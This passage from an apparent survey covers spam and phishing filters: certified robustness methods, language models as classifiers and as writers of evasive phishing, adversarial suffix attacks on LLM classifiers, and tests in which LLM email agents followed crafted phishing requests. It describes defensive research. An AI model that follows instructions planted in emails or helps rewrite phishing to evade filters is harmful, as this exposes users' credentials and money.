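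*Text-CRS* (2023) presented separate certificates for replacing, reordering, inserting and deleting words. For insertions and deletions, it limits the total distance that words move and how much their embeddings change. Deleting the first word of a 20-word text moves the other 19 words forward one place each and moves the gap 19 places to the end, for a total of 38. The method can certify a total of at most 20 for a text of that length. According to the analysis in *CERT-ED*, *Text-CRS* cannot guarantee protection against even one deletion at an arbitrary position in any text longer than two words, though it may cover changes near the end.

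CERT-ED deletes words from the copies instead of masking them, a method that *RS-Del* (2023) had introduced for sequences in general. A copy then gives no clue to the original length. If the program deletes each word with probability p, an added "Hello" disappears from a share p of the copies, which look just like copies of the original. All of r altered words disappear from a share pʳ. For two labels, the program can certify r edits if the vote share is at least

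0.5 + (1 − pʳ)

Replacing words is the worst case, so the formula covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. With p = 0.9, a guarantee against one edit requires a vote of 60%, against three edits 77%, and against six 97%. Seven edits would require more than 100%, so the guarantee can cover at most six.

The table shows results for 2,378 spam and legitimate emails averaging 228 words. The classifier is based on RoBERTa, which was 98.0% accurate without voting.

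| Words deleted | Average number left | Accuracy without an attack | Median number of certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 114 | 98.2% | 0 |
| 80% | 46 | 97.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 23 | 97.8% | 6 |
| 95% | 11 | 97.8% | 10 |
| 99% | 2 | 84.2% | 25 |

This method suits email unusually well, because about eleven random words are usually enough to recognise spam. Film reviews are harder, since whether a review is positive may depend on a single "not". With 90% of the words deleted, accuracy on reviews fell from 93.5% to 88.3%, and the median certificate covered two edits. The method also offers little for short texts such as text messages or forum comments, because deleting 90% of the eleven-word prize advertisement would leave about one word per copy.

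### Newer results and computing cost

A fixed deletion rate leaves too little text in a short email or more than necessary in a long one. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of longer texts. Its best version certified an average of 12.4 edits per email, against 5.0 for CERT-ED at 90% deletion, while accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.9%. Much of this gain probably comes from deleting more words overall, because CERT-ED already reached a median of ten edits at 95% deletion.

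*AdaptDel* also reports that the number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Such counts are a poor measure of security. With six edits, an attacker can produce more than 10³⁸ texts, because any of about 50,000 tokens can go in any position, but nearly all of these texts are nonsense.

Certifying one email took 13.9 seconds with RanMASK, 3.3 with CERT-ED and 1.9 with the best version of AdaptDel, on a single high-end graphics processor. Even at 1.9 seconds, a provider certifying 100 million emails a day would need about 2,100 such processors running continuously. But the provider can filter mail using the vote alone, without the proof. A vote of 100 copies takes roughly a fortieth as long as certification, so CERT-ED would need about 100 processors.

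Two newer methods are much faster but of limited use for email so far. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certifies robustness to character edits with a single run of a convolutional network, about 10,000 times as fast as earlier methods. Its certified accuracy on news articles was only 38.8% for one edited character and 13.9% for two. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the random copies with a calculation and cuts computation almost tenfold, but its tests were on images.

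Voting also helps against attacks that make more edits than the certified number. The *AdaptDel* experiments used 200 of the emails to compare voting with a form of adversarial training that shifts embeddings. The table shows accuracy under attack. Without an attack, all three classifiers scored between 95% and 98%.

| Attack | Adversarial training | CERT-ED | AdaptDel |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51.0% | 95.0% | 94.0% |
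| BERT-Attack | 57.5% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 79.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| CLARE (inserts, deletes and replaces words) | 96.0% | 95.0% | 93.5% |

Part of the advantage may be artificial, because a classifier that votes answers slowly, and the researchers counted an attack as a failure if it reached 3,000 queries or two hours without succeeding. *CERT-ED* also reports a test that avoids this problem, in which the attacker prepares the emails on an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. CERT-ED correctly labelled 94.3% of the emails that TextFooler had altered to fool RoBERTa.

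### What certificates are worth against spam

Spammers can make more than six or even 25 edits. Lowd and Meek's attacker needed about 30 good words, and Barracuda described invisible stories of 400 words. A spammer can also discard the advertisement and write another. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may make many edits.

Operators who want few false positives get even smaller certificates. Suppose a filter deletes 90% of the words and blocks a message only if at least 80% of the copies look like spam. Replacing three words can affect 27% of the copies, which might get a message through even if every copy of the original looked like spam. The largest possible certificate therefore falls from six edits to two. However, the higher threshold also makes it harder for edits to get a legitimate message blocked. *RS-Del* provides adjustable thresholds for this purpose.

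A certificate also guarantees only that the filter's answer stays the same, not that it is right. If the filter misses an advertisement and has a certificate for that message, it will miss all the close variants too. Phishing is a harder problem because a fraudster can copy a bank's genuine email and replace one link, which counts as one edit when the program splits text at spaces. A text filter with a certificate for the genuine email is then certain to pass the fraudulent one, so the operator has to check links and senders separately.

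Certificates are useful because they rule out the attacks that take the least effort. In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, where the spammer is penalized for each changed word, a certificate for ten edits means that evasion takes at least eleven. This rules out attacks that use only a few well-placed typos or synonyms, as many successful published attacks do. An invisible character inside "funding" also counts as one edit, but a campaign that splits every word would exceed any of these limits unless the filter removed the characters first. Certificates are less useful when software can rewrite a whole message as easily as one word.

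The other argument for certification is that it covers attacks nobody has published yet. A new attack cannot push accuracy below the certified figure as long as it stays within the permitted edits. Tests against known attacks don't provide this guarantee. Adversarial training looked effective against HotFlip until Huang, Stanforth and colleagues checked every version of each text that the permitted edits could produce. However, the certified figure applies only to the emails tested, and next month's spam may contain messages that the filter gets wrong even without disguise, so an operator would have to recalculate the figure on recent mail. At 1.9 seconds per email, certifying a sample of 2,400 takes about 75 minutes on one processor. An operator without enough computing power to certify all incoming mail could therefore still use certificates to compare filters before choosing one.

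## Language models as filters and as writers of spam, 2023 to 2026

Large language models, which learn to continue a text by training on enormous collections of writing, can rewrite a whole advertisement in seconds. They can also judge whether a message is spam without being trained on labelled messages.

### Classifying from instructions

The operator writes an instruction such as "Classify the following email as phishing or safe" and adds the message. The model computes a score for every token that could come next and normally answers with the highest-scoring one. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, used this method to ask three small models whether news articles were real or fake. They offered the answers A and B, and varied which letter meant "real" because models tend to favour A. If a is the score for the answer "phishing"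 and b the score for "safe", and no other answer counts, the probability of phishing is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = σ(a − b)

This is the sigmoid again, so the operator can set a threshold as before. But the two scores depend on the whole text, not on a fixed weight for each word. If a commercial service returns only text, the operator can ask the model to write a label and a confidence between 0 and 1.

The instruction can also list warning signs, include labelled examples or ask for reasoning. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, had models write the best arguments for and against a message being a scam, and then decide. More elaborate, tailored instructions raised the accuracy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B from 50% to 57%, but could lower that of OpenAI's larger o1.

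A language model can often recognize "fr3e" as "free" because its training text contains many misspellings and the surrounding words, "You won a … prize", leave few other meanings. It can also use the rest of the message to interpret an unfamiliar code word, as GPT-4o-mini did in the algospeak experiment. Training on general text helps with new kinds of scam too. Topcuoglu and colleagues found that a BERT classifier trained on scams performed poorly on unfamiliar ones, while the language models did better.

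A message can also contain instructions aimed at the model that reads it, a risk that word-counting filters do not have.

### False alarms, speed and cost

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari et al., 2025) tested three models that newer ones have since replaced. The test, LLM-PEA, began with 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails. The researchers then translated a smaller set into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, and had GPT-4o rephrase 189 phishing emails in professional language.

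| Model | Accuracy on 2,000 emails | Legitimate emails flagged, English | Legitimate emails flagged, translated | Rephrased phishing missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 10.0% | 13.7% | 8 of 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 2.4% | 24.1% | 24 of 189 |
| Grok-3 | 88% | 24.1% | 43.3% | 0 of 189 |

The translated set contained only nine phishing emails per language, and every model caught either eight (88.9%) or all nine. For a model that caught eight, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 99%. The false-alarm rates are more reliable because they are based on 170 legitimate emails per language. Grok-3 caught all the rephrased phishing emails but flagged almost a quarter of legitimate English emails, so it may label too much as phishing. For another part of the test, with 20 phishing emails, Hasan and colleagues report catch rates such as 97.5%, which would be 19.5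 emails, not a whole number. They did not test deliberate misspellings or homoglyphs.

False alarms were a problem in other tests too. Liu and colleagues, who built the phishing detector PiMRef, compared it with a filter that sends each email to GPT-4. The GPT-4 filter flagged 9.9% of legitimate emails in one collection. In the mailboxes of three researchers, where about 1% of messages were phishing, 14 of every 15 of its alarms were false, so it must have flagged roughly one legitimate email in eight. Topcuoglu and colleagues allowed a third label, "uncertain", which people had given to 29% of their 2,742 messages. The best model matched the human labels only 65% of the time. Many of those messages were ambiguous even to experts without more information about the sender or link.

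Speed and cost have improved more clearly. The GPT-4 filter took 5.66 seconds per email. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026) measured 1.0 to 1.3 seconds for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Llama 4 Maverick. These models cost $0.03 to $0.10 per 1,000 emails, so a provider filtering 100 million emails a day would pay $3,200 to $10,200 daily. Jev 1.13, a model that returns a label and a confidence without writing text, took 0.58 seconds and cost about half as much as the cheapest of the three.

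These prices are probably too low for real mail, because the models received only a few facts about each message, such as the sender, subject line and number of spelling mistakes, and not the message itself. Their accuracy of 73% to 79% is therefore also weak evidence of how well they would filter complete emails.

Malik and colleagues suggested that an operator could save money by using a cheap filter first and sending only doubtful messages to a language model, though they did not test this. But a well-disguised message that gets a very low spam score from the first filter would never reach the language model.

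### Larger models and adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger language models, which do better on most tasks, are also harder to fool. The study trained models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families as classifiers, using labelled examples for each task. The models had between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One task was to separate spam from legitimate email, which even the smallest model did with 98% accuracy.

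The study's strongest attack adds ten tokens to the end of a message. It finds them much as the search for universal triggers does, but runs a new search for each message. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and larger Qwen2.5 models were no more resistant than small ones.

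Adversarial training made models far more robust than increasing their size did. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more texts and trained the model on 1,000, some attacked and some ordinary. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more computing that small models reached the same robustness with less computing overall.

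The attacks used in training all added tokens at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues inserted the tokens nine tenths of the way through instead, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning. Jia and Liang's question-answering system had failed in the same way after training on texts with misleading sentences at the end.

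Howe and colleagues also compared the computing that each side needs. Let D be the amount spent on adversarial training, and A the amount an attacker must spend to succeed 2% of the time. Their results on spam roughly follow

A = c · Dˢ

with s below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, the operator would have to quadruple D to make the attacker double A. For a given D, however, c was higher for larger models. Howe and colleagues therefore think that defence could eventually become cheaper than attack if both models and adversarial training continue to grow.

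That forecast extends a trend beyond the sizes tested. The attack also requires white-box access, which a spammer rarely has. The operator trains the model once, while the attacker must run the attack for every text, but a spammer can reuse one successful text by sending it to millions of people.

### Rewriting the whole message

A language model can rewrite a message without any of the original's telltale words. It might turn the prize advertisement into "There is a reward in your account. You can collect it here." If none of these words has a weight in the invented filter, z falls to −3 and the score to 0.05. The sender doesn't need to query the filter or know its weights. The wording is also natural, unlike the WordNet synonyms of 2007 or TextFooler's "motorbike". Graham thought this kind of rewriting would require AI.

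Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, had GPT-4o rewrite old phishing emails, first with only an instruction and then with three examples added. One original threatened to block the recipient's account within 24 hours. The rewritten version politely announced that an account upgrade was available and kept the request to click a link. The table shows how many of 400 fraudulent emails each filter missed. Most of these emails promised large sums of money.

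| Filter | Original | Rewritten from an instruction | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 4 | 49 | 51 |
| Proofpoint | 1 | 27 | 24 |
| SpamAssassin | 4 | 43 | 60 |
| Naive Bayes | 12 | 51 | 64 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 19 | 33 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 | 76 | 89 |

Rewriting the emails multiplied every filter's misses, although each filter still caught more than three quarters of them. In a second collection, Gmail missed 11 of 600 emails before rewriting and 117 after. The senders stayed the same, so the wording must account for the increase. Language models were not always better filters than older methods, as Gemini 1.5 did worse than naive Bayes. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment on ordinary spam, in which accuracy fell from 96% to 78% when ChatGPT had written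 the messages.

A model can also write a different email for each recipient. Liu and colleagues used the public profiles of 681 researchers to generate 14,672 invitations, 98% of which mentioned the recipient's field. They later had GPT-4o rearrange the greeting, the story, the request and the closing in 500 of them. The table shows the share of phishing that each filter caught. HelpHed is a research classifier that combines features of the text and the format.

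| Filter | Ordinary phishing, 2015 to 2023 | Personalised emails | Personalised and rearranged | Legitimate emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Rspamd | 50.6% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.9% |
| HelpHed | 91.5% | 96.3% | 1.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4 filter | 36.6% | 76.0% | 47.6% | 9.9% |
| PiMRef | 91.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 1.2% |

SpamAssassin's result is weak evidence about language models, because the filter also missed nearly all the ordinary phishing in this test. Rspamd's drop is stronger evidence. HelpHed seemed to handle the personalised emails best until the order of their parts changed, so it had probably recognised them by their layout. PiMRef, which checks the sender's identity, was the most stable.

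More natural wording can also make a message more persuasive. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked links in phishing emails that AI had researched and written for them, 4.5 times the rate for generic messages.

### Changing the style of news

Misinformation detectors have a similar weakness if they judge an article partly by its style. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2023) describes an attack that uses a language model to rewrite fake articles in the style of a mainstream source such as CNN and real ones in the style of a tabloid such as the *National Enquirer*. According to Singh and colleagues, the attack lowered detectors' F1 scores by up to 38% and cost cents per article.

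Singh and colleagues ran the attack against Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. On average, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value. On one set of articles, the most damaging version cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 87% to 37%, which is worse than guessing. Its confidence stayed high, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on these articles grew from 1.6 to about 33 percentage points over the four versions of the attack. An operator who sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would therefore miss many errors.

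These figures overstate what a producer of fake news could achieve, because that person cannot rewrite other people's genuine articles as tabloid stories. Singh and colleagues did not report errors on real and fake articles separately, but their totals imply that Llama-3-8B accepted at least about a quarter of the fake ones. At 37% accuracy, 63% of its labels were wrong, and on a balanced set real articles could account for at most 50 of those 63 points. In a separate comparison, rewriting articles in a neutral tone did little harm to detection, while sensational and emotional rewrites caused most of the damage. Singh and colleagues caution that GPT-3.5 wrote all of these versions, and that its sensational style may be unusually uniform.

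### Newer models and calm requests

Models released in 2026 handle old phishing emails safely. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested six of these models as email assistants that could take actions such as reporting a message, archiving it, replying or clicking a link. All six (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.20, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K2.5) dealt safely with every phishing email from public collections. Most of those collections are from before 2009, so the models may have seen some of the emails in training.

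Tan and colleagues then had a language model write new phishing emails and revise its approach based on an assistant's responses. Claude Sonnet 5 handled every new email safely, whichever of the six models the emails had been adapted to, but several of the others did not. In one email that fooled Kimi K2.5, a supposed colleague mentioned an earlier meeting and asked for an access code so that a project could continue.

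Tan and colleagues found that phishing emails were most effective when they made calm requests that seemed to continue existing work. Gemini 3.5 Flash handled 67% of these emails safely, and GPT-5.4 handled 25% safely. Both models safely handled all of the urgent messages from people in authority. Four of nine other models handled fewer than 10% of the calm emails safely and did what the sender asked in more than 45% of cases.

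The percentages fit batches of only 12 phishing emails, so 25% would be three emails. The definition of a safe response is also broad, because it includes archiving or ignoring a message. In the batch where GPT-5.4 handled all the phishing safely, it treated about five legitimate emails the same way, judging by the combined score that Tan and colleagues report. The test still shows that a model's perfect record on old phishing is weak evidence of how it will handle newly written messages.

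### Retraining on generated text

Filter operators can use language models to produce training examples as easily as attackers can use them to write phishing. Afane and colleagues added phishing emails rewritten by language models to the training data of naive Bayes, logistic regression and a third word-based classifier. The classifiers' accuracy on rewritten phishing rose by 10% to 13%, and the best reached 94.4%.

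The test contained only phishing emails, so it could not reveal new false positives. Honest senders also use language models to write their mail, and a classifier that sees generated text only in the phishing half of its training data can learn to treat polished, generated prose as a sign of fraud. HelpHed shows how such a mistake might look, although it was not trained on generated text. When Liu and colleagues rewrote 500 legitimate emails in the style of their personalised phishing, HelpHed flagged 28.2% of them, about twice its usual rate. The operator should therefore also add rewritten legitimate mail to the training data, and test the classifier on text from models and instructions it has not seen.

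### What rewriting leaves unchanged

Easy rewriting favours the attacker as long as the filter checks only the wording. In the game described by Dalvi and colleagues, it reduces the attacker's penalty for changing a message to almost nothing, however many words change. But the attacker still needs a way to get money or information, such as a link, a reply address or a payment request. Filters can check links and senders, as Microsoft's did in the 2026 finance campaign, and advertisers still need a bank that will take their customers' payments.

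PiMRef shows that such evidence is strong but also produces false alarms. It flagged 250 of 90,155 legitimate emails from older collections, or 0.28%. Many of these came from organisations that used a mailing service or a parent company's address. The US tax authority, for example, sent a newsletter through govdelivery.com. Exempting the ten most frequent senders would have removed 216 of the 250 alarms. A word filter can't be corrected so simply, because the words that cause its mistakes also occur in spam.

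Cost also limits attackers, at least in bulk advertising. Running one of the three language models tested by Malik and colleagues once per message costs $32 to $102 per million messages, and writing an advertisement would probably cost more than labelling one. Storm's pharmacy campaign took in $7.86 per million emails in 2008. An advertiser with similar returns could not afford a new text for every recipient, but could generate a few thousand versions and send each to many people. A filter can then recognise the repeated text. Phishers can easily afford a new text for each recipient, because a single stolen password or diverted payment may be worth thousands of dollars.

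Attackers have the greatest advantage when they have taken over a real colleague's account and ask for information by reply. The address is genuine, there may be no link to check, and a rewritten request can look like any other work email. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases from PiMRef's scope and recommend looking for unusual sender behaviour and adding controls to how organisations approve payments.
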